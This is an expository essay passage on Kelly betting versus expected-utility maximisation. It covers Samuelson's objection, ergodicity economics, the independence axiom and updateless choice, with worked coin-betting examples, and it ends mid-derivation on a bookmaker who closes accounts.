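The table shows what happens if the bettor plays ten rounds with her coin and then stops. Wealth is in multiples of her starting wealth.

| Stake in each round | Mean | Median | Chance of finishing ahead | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 63% | 0 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.48 | 1.22 | 63% | 0 |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 38% | 0 |
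| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The high mean in the last row comes entirely from a 0.6 per cent chance of ten heads, which would multiply her money by 1,024. With Kelly betting, ten heads would multiply it by only 6.19. Kelly betting isn't especially safe either. She loses money if she sees five heads or fewer, which happens 37 per cent of the time, and ten tails would leave her with 11 per cent of her starting money.

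### What the policy rule prescribes

A bettor who cares about expected dollars can find her best policy for these ten rounds by backward induction. Let V_k(w) be the highest expected final wealth she can achieve with w dollars and k rounds left, so V₀(w) = w. In the last round, a stake of s gives

0.6(w + s) + 0.4(w − s) = w + 0.2s.

This increases with s, so she stakes everything and V₁(w) = 1.2w. With two rounds left, a stake of s is worth 1.2 · (w + 0.2s), which is again highest when she stakes everything. Repeating the step gives V_k(w) = 1.2^k · w. The calculation allows every possible stake at every history, so no policy, including those that vary the stake after wins and losses, has a higher mean than staking everything each time. The policy rule therefore agrees with the forward-looking action rule, as the theorem in the previous section requires, and also with the myopic rule.

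If she starts with 100 dollars and follows this policy for a hundred rounds, she has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²³ of ending with about 10³² dollars, and otherwise she loses everything. Most people would hate this policy. Another commenter on *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* argues that they should therefore doubt that anyone's utility is linear in money, since a bettor with linear utility endorses the policy before she starts and has no reason to regret it afterwards.

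With logarithmic utility the induction goes differently. If V_k(w) is now the highest expected logarithm of final wealth, then V₀(w) = ln w, and with one round left she maximises

0.6 ln(w + s) + 0.4 ln(w − s) = ln w + g(s/w).

She stakes a fifth of her wealth, so V₁(w) = ln w + 0.0201. Each earlier round adds another 0.0201, whatever her wealth, and adding a constant doesn't change which stake is best. So she stakes a fifth in every round under all three rules.

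A bettor with logarithmic utility makes the same bets whether or not she looks ahead, even when later rounds depend on what she learns in earlier ones. In the game where the house draws her coin from a bag of two, she stakes 20 dollars first in either case, because a better second bet adds the same amount to her expected utility however much money she has when she makes it. A bettor with square-root utility stakes more at first if she looks ahead.

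Both square-root and logarithmic utility belong to a family called power utility, u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where γ measures aversion to risk and γ = 1 stands for the logarithm. The best stake for one round with win probability p and loss probability q satisfies

p · (1 + f)^(−γ) = q · (1 − f)^(−γ).

Solving for f gives

f = (k − 1)/(k + 1), with k = (p/q)^(1/γ).

| γ | Utility | Stake in each round |
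|---|---|---|
| 0 | w | 100% |
| ½ | √w | 38.5% |
| 1 | ln w | 20% |
| 2 | −1/w | 10.1% |
| 5 | −1/(4w⁴) | 4.1% |

These stakes stay the same however many rounds remain. A round played at the best stake multiplies the value of any sum of money by the same factor, so the bettor faces the same choice in every round, at a different scale. Ziemba credits this result to papers by Jan Mossin in 1968 and Paul Samuelson in 1969. The bettor with γ = 2 will stake about 10 per cent each time even if she plans for a thousand rounds.

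A cap on winnings can make even a bettor who maximizes expected dollars cautious. In an experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey, 61 people each received 25 dollars to bet on a coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads. They had half an hour, enough for about 300 tosses, and the prize was capped at 250 dollars. The players won 91 dollars on average and 28 per cent of them went broke. Staking 12 per cent of their money each time would have given them a 95 per cent chance of reaching the cap and average winnings of 242 dollars. With so many rounds and such a low cap, a bettor has little to gain from large stakes and a lot to lose. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* interprets an exact solution of almost the same game as roughly Kelly betting. A reply to it disputes this, arguing that 300 rounds are too few for Kelly betting to be close to optimal and that the best stakes often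 differ greatly from Kelly stakes.

Scoring rules outside expected utility give other answers. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the mean of the logarithmic growth by its standard deviation, and applies this to the same 60 per cent coin. The score improves as the stake shrinks, so the paper recommends not betting at all.

### What Kelly betting achieves for any bettor

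Kelly did not assume that his gambler had logarithmic utility. He wrote that the reason for maximising the expected logarithm "has nothing to do with the value function" the gambler attaches to money. Logarithms matter because they turn a product of gains and losses into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies. Kelly contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler's total is already a sum, so he should put the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest expected return.

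Kelly claimed that a gambler who does reinvest, and who stakes the growth-maximising share, will with probability one eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead. This is because the difference between the logarithms of their wealth after n rounds is about n times the difference between their growth rates, so it increases without limit. Kelly made the claim only for a game that never ends. For a game that stops after a set number of bets, he said the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or having a fortune.

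Kelly left open how his rule compares with policies whose stakes change from round to round. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, compared it with any rival policy whose stakes depend on past results. He showed that the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's wealth converges with probability one to a limit whose expected value is at most 1. If the expected log wealth that the rival gives up by departing from the Kelly stake sums to infinity over all rounds, and the rival never risks everything, the Kelly bettor's wealth grows without bound relative to the rival's.

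If the total is finite, the rival can stay ahead for ever. Suppose she stakes a quarter of her money in the first round and a fifth in every later round. If the first toss lands heads, which happens 60 per cent of the time, she has 1.25 times her starting money and the Kelly bettor has 1.2 times, and she keeps this lead of about 4 per cent permanently. *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (Thorp, 1975) defends Kelly betting but warns that there are subtleties in the usual claim that it beats any "essentially different" strategy.

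Breiman's other main result is that, under a technical condition this coin meets, no policy reaches a distant target in fewer rounds on average than Kelly betting. Another policy may reach a nearer target faster, but only by a limited number of rounds, and that limit is the same for every policy and target. To multiply her money by a thousand, the bettor needs roughly 350 rounds on average if she stakes 20 per cent and about 460 if she stakes 10 per cent.

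The answer changes if the bettor has a deadline. Breiman also worked out how to maximise the chance of reaching a target within n rounds. At even odds, the bettor can choose a set of heads-and-tails sequences and arrange her stakes so that she reaches the target on those sequences and ends with nothing on the others. If the set contains k of the 2ⁿ sequences, she needs to start with k/2ⁿ of the target. She should therefore choose as many sequences as she can afford, starting with the most probable.

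Suppose she has 100 dollars and needs 200 after three rounds. With 100 dollars, she can make sure of reaching 200 in any four of the eight possible sequences. She chooses the four most probable, which are those with at least two heads, and so succeeds with probability 0.648. She first stakes 50 dollars. If she wins, she stakes another 50, which takes her to 200 if she wins again. If she loses that second bet, she is back to 100 and stakes everything on the last toss. If she loses the first toss, she stakes everything on each of the other two. Kelly betting can't succeed here, because even three heads would bring her only to 172.80 dollars.

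The same method shows that ranking policies by median wealth doesn't lead to Kelly betting either. In the ten-round game, betting a fifth of her wealth each round gives the highest median of any fixed share, 1.22 times her starting wealth. If she can vary her stakes, she can choose the 275 most probable of the 1,024 sequences, which have a combined probability of just over one half. She then ends with 3.72 times her starting wealth if one of them occurs and nothing otherwise, so her median is 3.72 times her starting wealth.

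Bell and Cover (1980), in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, found that Kelly betting also does well in a single round when two investors start with equal capital and each wants to maximise the chance of ending with at least as much money as the other. Staking the Kelly share isn't enough on its own, because if one bettor stakes the Kelly share of 20 per cent and the other stakes 21 per cent, the second is ahead after heads and so wins 60 per cent of the time.

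Bell and Cover's solution is to take a fair gamble first. The investor exchanges her capital for a random multiple of it, drawn evenly from between 0 and 2, and invests the result in the Kelly proportions. No rival can then match or beat her with a probability above one half. The proof uses the average ratio of the rival's wealth to Kelly wealth. For the coin, a rival who stakes f has an average ratio of

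0.6 · (1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4 · (1 − f)/0.8 = 1,

whatever f is. If the rival's wealth is R times Kelly wealth, the random multiple is no greater than R with a probability of at most R/2. Since R averages 1, the rival's chance of success is at most one half. She can take a fair gamble of her own beforehand, but it doesn't help her, because it leaves the average of R unchanged.

Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, extended this to games of many rounds and to any payoff that never falls as the ratio of one investor's wealth to the other's rises. The preliminary gamble depends on the payoff, but the investment that follows is always the Kelly one. They concluded that good short-term and long-run performance do not essentially conflict, which is true when performance is measured against a rival. Betting everything in each of ten rounds gives four times the Kelly bettor's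 mean wealth in dollars, but the average ratio of its wealth to Kelly wealth is also 1, because a dollar adds less to the ratio when the Kelly bettor is also rich.

### Samuelson's objection

Ross reports that some writers took the long-run results to mean that any choice other than Kelly betting would be irrational. Samuelson (1971), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, accepted the results but rejected this conclusion. As the number of rounds grows, a Kelly bettor becomes virtually certain to end with more money than someone who follows a different fixed-share policy, but her policy need not have higher expected utility for any finite number of rounds, however large. His counterexample was power utility. Unless γ = 1, the Kelly stake does not maximize expected utility at any horizon, and it never becomes a good approximation to the stake that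 does.

The 60 per cent coin shows how large the error can be. Consider a bettor with utility −1/w, whose best policy is to stake 10.1 per cent. After 1,000 rounds, a Kelly bettor on the same tosses is ahead of her with a probability of about 94 per cent. Should she have copied the Kelly bettor? To maximise her expected utility, she needs to make the average of 1/w as small as possible. Each round of Kelly betting multiplies this average by

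0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1,

so to her, 1,000 rounds of Kelly betting are worth exactly the same as not betting. Each round of her own policy multiplies the average by about 0.9899. Over 1,000 rounds, that makes her policy as good to her as receiving more than 25,000 times her starting wealth for certain.

For a bettor with utility −1/w, Kelly betting is no better than not betting at all, because rare runs with many tails leave her with a minute fraction of her money. As the game gets longer, such runs become less likely but the losses in them become worse, and for this bettor the two effects cancel. The equation behind this result is the one Bell and Cover use, applied to a rival who never bets. They count it in Kelly's favour that the ratio of any bettor's wealth to Kelly wealth averages at most 1.

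Samuelson made the same point in letters to Ziemba with three investors. Tom has square-root utility, Dick has logarithmic utility, and Harriet has utility −1/w. A stock turns each dollar into either 4 dollars or 25 cents with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. In each period, Tom puts all his money in the stock, Dick puts in half, and Harriet puts in two ninths. If Tom or Harriet switches to Dick's share, the policy's certain equivalent, meaning the sure sum they would consider just as good, falls by 10 per cent per period, or about 65 per cent over ten periods. Tom's wealth is equally likely to be multiplied or divided by four in each period, so it swings widely but never reaches zero. Ziemba's added claim that Tom will eventually go bankrupt is therefore not true of this stock.

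Samuelson also considered people whose utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth. For them, Kelly betting can be the best policy that always stakes the same share of wealth, but some policy that varies the share is better. That policy usually takes more risk than Kelly betting when the bettor is poor and less when she is rich. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he grants that the Kelly bettor will almost surely beat someone who follows their own taste for risk. In *The Backward Art of Investing Money*, he recommends maximising long-run growth only to people with logarithmic utility.

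### How defenders of Kelly betting reply

Ziemba says Samuelson's points are correct in theory, but thinks they don't weaken the practical case for Kelly betting. In a simulation he describes, an investor starts with 1,000 dollars and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 per cent of the stake. Over 1,000 runs, Kelly betting had a median result of 17,269 dollars, and in 166 runs it multiplied the starting money by more than a hundred. Staking half the Kelly share had a median result of 8,043 dollars and multiplied the starting money by more than a hundred in only one run. But Kelly betting lost money in 13 per cent of the runs, compared with under 5 per cent for half Kelly, and in its worst run it turned 1,000 dollars into 18.

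Kelly stakes can be very large when a loss is unlikely. In Ziemba's example, the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai made an investment with an 80 per cent chance of doubling his money, a 19 per cent chance of returning it and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all. The Kelly share is 97.5 per cent of his wealth, but Pabrai invested 10 per cent. He had other opportunities and could have misjudged the probabilities, so his smaller stake doesn't show what he thought of Kelly betting. Ziemba recommends staking less than the full Kelly share, which has much the same effect as choosing a γ above 1.

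In a reply quoted by Ziemba, Harry Markowitz thinks it reasonable to say that one investor does better than another in the long run if the first investor's wealth eventually exceeds the second's and stays higher forever. He accepts that this doesn't tell an investor with a finite life what to do. He adds that Kelly betting becomes optimal in the limit if utility depends on the rate of growth achieved rather than on final wealth. David Luenberger's related approach starts from preferences over infinite sequences of wealth. Ziemba offers it as an answer to the complaint that a limit of expected utilities is not itself an expected utility.

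Markowitz and Luenberger thus defend Kelly betting by changing what the investor cares about. In 1971, Samuelson had already called the average compound return an arbitrary thing to maximise. Ole Peters tries to show that it isn't arbitrary in his work on ergodicity economics, which the next section discusses.

Bell and Cover respond to Samuelson's worry about circular preferences, described in the previous section. They compare portfolios by the average ratio of their returns and, separately, by expected logarithm. Comparing expected logarithms can't produce circular preferences, and the same portfolio ranks first under both comparisons. This makes "the best portfolio" well defined for investors who accept either comparison, but it gives Harriet no reason to accept either.

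### Betting without a last round

The backward induction for expected dollars began with the last round. Now suppose the casino never closes and the bettor can spend her money only after she leaves.

Let πₙ be the policy of staking everything for n rounds and then leaving. Its mean is 1.2ⁿ times her starting wealth, so playing one more round is always an improvement. As n increases, these policies approach the policy of staking everything for ever. A bettor who follows that policy still has money after n rounds with a probability of 0.6ⁿ, which falls towards zero, so she goes broke with probability one. If W_n is her wealth after n rounds, then

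lim E[W_n] = ∞, but E[lim W_n] = 0.

Each πₙ is better than the one before, but the policy they approach is worse than never betting. So we can't infer the value of an endless policy from the values of its finite versions.

A bettor who uses the policy rule must pick the best policy, but there isn't one. Staking everything for ever is worth nothing, and each πₙ is worse than πₙ₊₁.

The forward-looking action rule fails as well. Suppose the bettor could choose at every history so that each choice was best given her later ones. Then w dollars would always be worth at least w to her, since she could leave with them. Staking everything once more would be worth at least 1.2w, so she would never leave while she had money. But if she never leaves, her money is worth nothing to her, which contradicts its being worth at least w.

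In the discussion of *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, one commenter found it suspicious that a limit on the number of rounds helps the bettor, since a rational agent could have adopted the limit voluntarily. The bettor could decide to leave after 100 rounds, but nothing in her preferences favours 100 over 101. A closing time after 100 rounds, however, makes π₁₀₀ the best policy available.

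With unlimited time, she doesn't need to risk ruin to get a high mean. She can stake a fifth of her money, the Kelly fraction, in each round until she reaches a target and then leave. Her wealth will pass any target with probability one, and multiplying it by a million takes about 690 rounds on average. But she has no best policy, because she could always set a higher target. Logarithmic utility doesn't solve this, since the logarithm of the target also rises without limit. Another commenter similarly points out that a Kelly bettor who always wants another round never leaves the casino either. A best policy does exist if money beyond some sum is worth nothing to her, because she can bet until she has that sum and then leave.

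A random closing time helps only if it is likely to come soon. Suppose the casino may close after any round, and the bettor must stay until it does, then keeps what she has. If the chance of closing is 20 per cent after each round, staking everything gives a mean of six times her starting wealth, the highest of any policy. If the chance is 10 per cent, the mean is infinite whether she stakes everything or 60 per cent of her money in each round, so she can't use expected dollars to choose between these policies. Thorp (2006) notes that a version of this problem, known as the St. Petersburg paradox, arises for every utility function without an upper limit, including the logarithm.

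## Is long-run growth a different goal from expected utility?

Samuelson held that a bettor's stake should depend on her tastes, and that Kelly betting suits only people with logarithmic utility. Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, gives tastes a much smaller role. He thinks that people should maximise the long-run growth of their wealth, and that logarithms enter the calculation because wealth often compounds. He and his collaborators call this approach ergodicity economics, and his paper *The ergodicity problem in economics* presents it as a correction to the foundations of economic theory.

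### A coin that multiplies wealth

The standard example appears in Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. A gambler tosses a fair coin again and again. Heads raises her whole wealth by 50 per cent and tails cuts it by 40 per cent. After one round her wealth is on average

½ · 1.5 + ½ · 0.6 = 1.05

times what it was, so the mean grows by 5 per cent per round. But a head and a tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In a long run about half the tosses are heads, so her wealth shrinks by a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

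If she starts with 1,000 dollars and plays 100 rounds, her mean final wealth is about 131,500 dollars and her median is 5.15 dollars. She has a 14 per cent chance of finishing ahead. About two thirds of the mean comes from 100-round games with at least 70 heads, which happen about once in 25,000 tries.

Peters calls the mean an *ensemble average* because it is the average amount each gambler would have if a very large group played separately. A *time average* is taken over more and more rounds played by one gambler. He calls a quantity *ergodic* if its two averages are equal. The change in the gambler's wealth is not ergodic. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) hold that an expected value is meaningful only if there is a real ensemble or the quantity is ergodic.

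The gambler does badly partly because she has to stake all her wealth each time. If she could stake a quarter of it, the Kelly share for this coin, heads would multiply her wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so it would grow by about 0.6 per cent per round in the long run.

### From the dynamics to a utility function

Peters and Adamou start from the *dynamics*, meaning how wealth changes from one round to the next. They then look for an increasing function v of wealth whose changes have the same probabilities in every round, however rich the gambler is. For the coin, v is the logarithm, because heads always adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to ln x and tails always subtracts 0.511. The expected change in ln x is −0.053, and by the law of large numbers her own average change over many rounds approaches the same value. The change in ln x is therefore ergodic, although the change in x isn't.

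The gambler should then choose the option with the highest average change in v. Since v rises with wealth, the probability that choosing this way makes her richer than choosing otherwise approaches one as time passes.

If a bet adds or subtracts fixed sums, the changes in wealth already have the same probabilities in every round, so v(x) = x and the gambler maximises expected dollars. For wealth that moves continuously, Peters and Adamou's general rule is that the slope of v at x is proportional to 1/b(x), where b(x) is the size of the random fluctuations at wealth x. Fluctuations proportional to √x, for example, give the square-root utility that Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728. If fluctuations shrink as people get richer, v curves upwards, and a growth maximiser behaves like someone who loves risk.

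Not every process has such a function. The trend in wealth, a(x), must also satisfy

a(x) = b(x) · (α/β + b′(x)/2),

where α and β are the constant trend and fluctuation size of v. An investor whose wealth fluctuates in proportion to its size has b(x) = σx, which makes the right-hand side proportional to x. If she also draws a fixed salary s, her trend is s + μx, and the equation fails. The recipe therefore gives no utility function to a person with savings and a job.

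Where v exists, its average change over time equals its expected change, so maximising growth is the same as maximising expected utility with u = v. Peters and Adamou also prove the converse that, for any utility function with a smooth enough inverse, there are dynamics under which maximising its expected value maximises growth. As long as the dynamics stay the same, expected utility theory can therefore prescribe any choice that ergodicity economics does. Ergodicity economics adds a claim about where the utility function should come from. The two theories can prescribe different choices when one person faces different dynamics at different times.

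### A bet on which the two rules disagree

Suppose a bettor has 1,000 dollars and faces an even chance of winning 600 or losing 500. If the bet repeats by adding and subtracting these sums, her wealth grows by 50 dollars per round on average, so a growth maximiser accepts. A bettor with logarithmic utility who considers this bet alone finds that

½ ln 1,600 + ½ ln 500 = ln 894,

so accepting is worth the same to her as having 894 dollars for certain, and she refuses. She would refuse at any wealth below 3,000 dollars.

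If the bet instead repeats as a gain of 60 per cent or a loss of 50 per cent, the growth maximiser refuses too, because one gain and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The first round has the same possible results in both cases, so she has to know how a bet would repeat before she can evaluate it, even if she will play it only once.

Her case for accepting the additive bet is that after enough rounds she will almost certainly be richer than if she had refused. This assumes she can keep playing while in debt. If she must stop once she can't cover a loss of 500 dollars, she has about a 75 per cent chance of eventually stopping with less than half the money she would have kept by refusing. A defender of Peters can reply that this game isn't additive, because the gains and losses stop when her wealth nears zero. But hardly anyone can borrow without limit, so purely additive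 dynamics are rare for large stakes.

### What economists object to

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, deny that expected utility assumes ergodicity. The theory assigns a number to each probability distribution and ranks them by these numbers. It doesn't require anyone to receive the average, over time or across a group, and the choice may happen only once. Frank Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage don't mention such averages in their classic arguments for expected utility. Doctor and colleagues add that the growth-rate rule does need ergodicity, because without it the time average and the expected value of v would differ.

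They also give a case in which maximising growth looks absurd. A person with 10,000 dollars chooses between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 in every round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power 200,000. She is certain to end up with a thousandth of a cent under A, and has a probability above 0.999 of ending up with 10 million dollars under B. But the growth rate, measured in powers of ten, is −3 per round under A and about −19 under B, so a growth maximiser chooses A.

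The example relies on the short horizon. A becomes more likely than not to be ahead only after about 6,900 rounds. Until then, B has probably multiplied her wealth by 10 in every round. The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, since a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth also chooses A. Doctor and colleagues show that a result about the long-run limit can be a poor guide to a choice over three rounds. They also point out that people spend money along the way, for example while raising children, so wealth in the distant future isn't their only concern.

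The statistics blog post *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020) also sides with the economists, arguing that they already know that betting once differs from betting 50 or 100 times.

In the current version of their paper, Peters and Adamou answer that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". They claim such a person is certain to lose utility over time unless her utility function is v. The claim holds for someone who values money linearly and keeps accepting the 1.5/0.6 coin, but not in general. The bettor with utility −1/w from the previous section stakes about 10 per cent of her wealth on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. In the long run, her wealth grows by about 1.5 per cent per round with probability one, and her utility rises with it. She accepts slower growth than a Kelly bettor in return for less risk.

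### Comparing different kinds of growth

*Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) lists axioms that a growth maximiser's preferences must satisfy, in an attempt to give the theory the same kind of foundation as expected utility. The agent ranks whole random paths of wealth. Her ranking must be complete and transitive, she must prefer more money to less, and two further axioms govern mixtures. An "ergodicity axiom" also requires her to prefer one path to another exactly when some function f of wealth has a higher long-run average change along it. Lawson concludes that she maximises the expected value of f.

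The ergodicity axiom is close to a statement of the growth-rate rule, so it gives someone who wants something else no reason to adopt the rule. The axioms also conflict when wealth compounds. For example, if three accounts grow by 3, 2 and 1 per cent a year with certainty, one of the axioms about mixtures implies that a portfolio with a small enough share in the 3 per cent account and the rest in the 1 per cent account is worse than the 2 per cent account. But a single dollar growing at 3 per cent eventually overtakes any sum growing at 2 per cent. Every such portfolio therefore has a long-run growth rate of 3 per cent, and a growth maximiser prefers it to the 2 per cent account.

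Lawson concedes that people die well before the long-run limit is reached, and suggests adding a personal measure of risk aversion to f. That would bring back the individual preferences that Peters hoped to do without.

It is also unclear how the growth-rate rule should compare an additive gamble with a multiplicative one. In the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*, a commenter argues that the rule can't rank them, since no single function makes both ergodic. The essay's author replies that one applies a different function to each. But the resulting rates are in different units, so fifty dollars per round can't be compared with 0.6 per cent per round.

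Peters and Adamou's underlying criterion, which favours whichever option almost certainly leaves the agent richer in the end, does produce a ranking. Suppose she has 1,000 dollars and can either receive 50 dollars per round or let her money grow by about 0.6 per cent per round. Growth overtakes the income after about 535 rounds, so by this criterion she should choose growth. She should also prefer 1,000 dollars growing by one part in a million per round to an income of a million dollars per round, although she would have to wait about 24 million rounds to be richer.

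Growth and expected utility differ more clearly when payment dates are uncertain. Suppose a person repeatedly waits for a 100-dollar payment that arrives after one week or three with equal probability. Her rate of gain is 100 dollars per week in the first case and 33 in the second, for an expected rate of 67. Over a long period she receives 100 dollars every two weeks on average, which is 50 per week. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) proves that no utility function of wealth makes the two averages equal for such gambles.

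### An experiment with both kinds of gamble

If circumstances determine the utility function, the same person should take more risk with additive gambles than with multiplicative ones. Meder and colleagues tested this prediction in Copenhagen and published their results in 2021. Doctor and colleagues describe the design, based on a preliminary version of the study. Each participant completed two treatments and started each with about 1,000 Danish kroner, roughly 150 dollars. In each treatment, they made 312 choices between two gambles with even odds. In one treatment the gambles added or subtracted money, and in the other they multiplied the participant's money by a factor above or below one. At the end, the experimenters picked ten of the 312 rounds at random, played out the gambles the participant had chosen and paid the result.

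According to Lawson's summary, participants chose as if their utility was approximately logarithmic in the multiplicative treatment and linear in the additive one. Peters and Adamou consider this robust evidence for their theory and cite a 2022 experiment by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues as further support.

Doctor and colleagues dispute the interpretation. Meder's team applied expected utility to each round as if it were the only one and paid out immediately. But participants received only the final sum, so a proper test would apply the theory to the distribution of final sums. Participants could not have calculated this distribution, because they didn't know which gambles were coming. Many people avoid unknown odds and complicated calculations, and multiplying gains make the odds harder to know and the calculations harder to do, so the extra caution may have nothing to do with growth. The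 experimenters also replaced sequences that would have ended below zero or above 4,000 kroner. A limit on winnings can make people cautious by itself, as it would in the capped coin game from the previous section.

These objections are other possible explanations for the shift, but they don't establish which explanation is correct. Without the limits and the unknown odds, someone with linear utility would choose the option with the higher mean in both treatments, and someone with logarithmic utility would be cautious in both. The fact that the same people changed their choices between treatments is therefore some evidence that circumstances matter. It is weaker evidence that people maximise long-run growth, since only ten rounds counted towards their pay.

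### Does maximising growth break the independence axiom?

*On The Independence Axiom* draws a broader conclusion from ergodicity economics, that rational agents may violate the independence axiom. This axiom says that mixing the same chance of a third lottery C into lotteries A and B must not change which of the two an agent prefers. The paper argues that people who study growth rates and people who study updateless choice have separately discovered that rational agents may violate it.

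The most famous violation of independence is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer one million euros for certain to an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. In each choice, both options share an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is one million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so this pattern of preferences violates independence.

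The author thinks the pattern is reasonable because the sure million provides a floor. One commenter points out that the author gives the opposite advice elsewhere in the essay, that a large safety net should make people bolder. Another says that winning nothing is more disappointing after turning down a certain million, so it counts as a different outcome and the pattern doesn't violate the independence axiom. The author replies that if outcomes can include such feelings, no behaviour could violate the axiom.

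Growth rates enter the argument through the function v, which the author says depends on the whole process, including the shared part C. The agent should use logarithms if C is multiplicative and plain dollars if it is additive, so changing C can reverse her preference between A and B.

This reversal doesn't occur when all the gambles are multiplicative. Suppose that in each round she faces A with probability t and C otherwise, and write g(A) for the growth rate of A alone. Her overall growth rate is

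t · g(A) + (1 − t) · g(C).

Replacing A with B changes this by t · (g(B) − g(A)), whatever C is, so a growth maximiser obeys independence exactly. If a single toss at the start decides which process she gets for ever, her long-run growth rate depends on that toss. Peters and Adamou's conditions exclude such processes, so their theory doesn't rank them. It also doesn't rank a round-by-round mixture of additive and multiplicative bets, because no single v suits both.

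The essay makes a similar mistake about the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and most people would rather bet on red than on black. The author explains this by claiming that for a fixed stake f the growth rate, p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), is concave in the probability p, so that uncertainty about p lowers it. The formula is actually linear in p, so averaging over possible urns gives the same growth rate as using the average p.

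The author has a better point about Armstrong's theorem, under which an agent who faces many independent lotteries should care almost only about their means. The theorem applies to gains that add up. When gains multiply, the standard deviation of wealth can grow faster than the mean. After 100 rounds of the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, the standard deviation is about 4,600 times the mean.

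Several commenters doubt that a growth maximiser differs from an ordinary agent with logarithmic utility. Such an agent has fixed preferences that satisfy independence. On their view, she bets cautiously when wealth compounds and almost risk-neutrally when gains are small and additive because the two problems differ.

The match isn't perfect. At 1,000 dollars, the growth maximiser accepts the bet of 600 against 500, while the agent with logarithmic utility refuses it as a single bet. But she accepts the first bet in a long enough series if she looks ahead and may stop when she likes. If she bets only while she has more than 500 dollars, she has some chance of never falling that low, in which case her wealth grows without limit. The two still differ once she is down to 500 dollars. She stops because another loss would leave her with nothing, whereas under the rule for additive dynamics she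 would keep betting.

So the commenters are wrong that the bets are always the same, but these differences don't show a violation of independence. The author replies that a growth maximiser has preferences over wealth processes, not just over distributions of final wealth. If so, the independence axiom doesn't apply to those preferences, because it is usually stated for final wealth.

### Does updateless choice break it?

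The essay's other argument comes from a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in this area, who called expected utility maximisation "a mistake". As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that an agent who makes an observation stops caring about the possible worlds where the observation came out differently. An updateless agent still cares about them, so he concluded that these arguments fail.

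An updateless agent can rank whole policies by expected utility, and then the branches that didn't happen usually don't affect which action is best in the branch that did. A commenter argues that such an agent may look inconsistent action by action but obeys independence when she chooses between policies. In a 2012 argument, Benja Fallenstein imagines a genie that compares complete plans for every possible situation, so it chooses a policy much as an updateless agent does. The essay's author concedes that independence is "very nearly trivially true" for this genie.

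Independence fails if the value of what happens in one branch depends on what happens in another. In a 2009 post, written by his account two months before he wrote up updateless decision theory, Dai argued that this can happen when an agent doesn't know which of several copies of itself it is. Suppose a woman will wake up as two copies, neither of whom knows which one she is. One will learn language C, and she can choose French or German for the other. She wants the copies to know different languages, so she prefers German if C is French and French if C is German. To her, the options look like two lotteries that share the outcome C, but both outcomes of the one she picks will happen. Dai says that Vladimir Nesov then extended the point to more general kinds of uncertainty. The extension is harder to accept for an ordinary coin toss, because only one branch becomes real and the agent needs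 a reason to care how it fits with the other.

Garrabrant's own approach, geometric rationality, uses geometric averages where expected utility uses ordinary ones, and he titled one of his posts *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. Whether using a geometric average breaks the independence axiom depends on what is being averaged. Ranking gambles by the geometric average of final wealth is the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility, which satisfies the axiom.

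The result is different when the average is taken across people. Suppose a parent can give a car to either of two children, and each child's utility is 1 with the car and 0 without it. If the parent multiplies the children's expected utilities and takes the square root, giving the car to either child scores 0, while tossing a fair coin to decide who gets it scores ½. This violates independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either one. Fallenstein responds to cases like this by arguing that a parent who values a fair procedure should count the procedure as part of the outcome.

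## What if the agent's bets change the bets it is offered later?

In the games so far, the bettor's stake in one round never changed the bet on offer in the next. Real bookmakers, betting pools and markets do react to stakes. Suppose the bettor knows exactly how they react, and they react only to bets that she actually makes. (A later section deals with reactions that she has to learn.)

### A bookmaker who closes accounts

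The bettor has logarithmic utility and plans to bet ten rounds on her usual 60 per cent coin at even odds. Her bookmaker honours any bet, but he dislikes customers who bet like professionals and permanently closes her account after she stakes more than 10 per cent of her wealth.

To decide what to stake, she needs to know only her wealth, the number of rounds left and whether the account is open. This summary of her history is called a *state*. Any two histories that lead to the same state leave her with the same options and the same chances from then on.

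She can now work backwards. Let c_k be the most that k remaining rounds can add to her expected log wealth while the account is open. In the last round she has no account to protect, so she makes the ordinary Kelly stake of 20 per cent and c₁ = 0.0201. In any earlier round, a 20 per cent stake earns 0.0201 once and nothing afterwards. A 10 per cent stake earns

0.6 ln 1.1 + 0.4 ln 0.9 = 0.0150

and keeps the account open. Smaller stakes also keep it open but earn less, so

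c_k = max(0.0201, 0.0150 + c_{k−1}).

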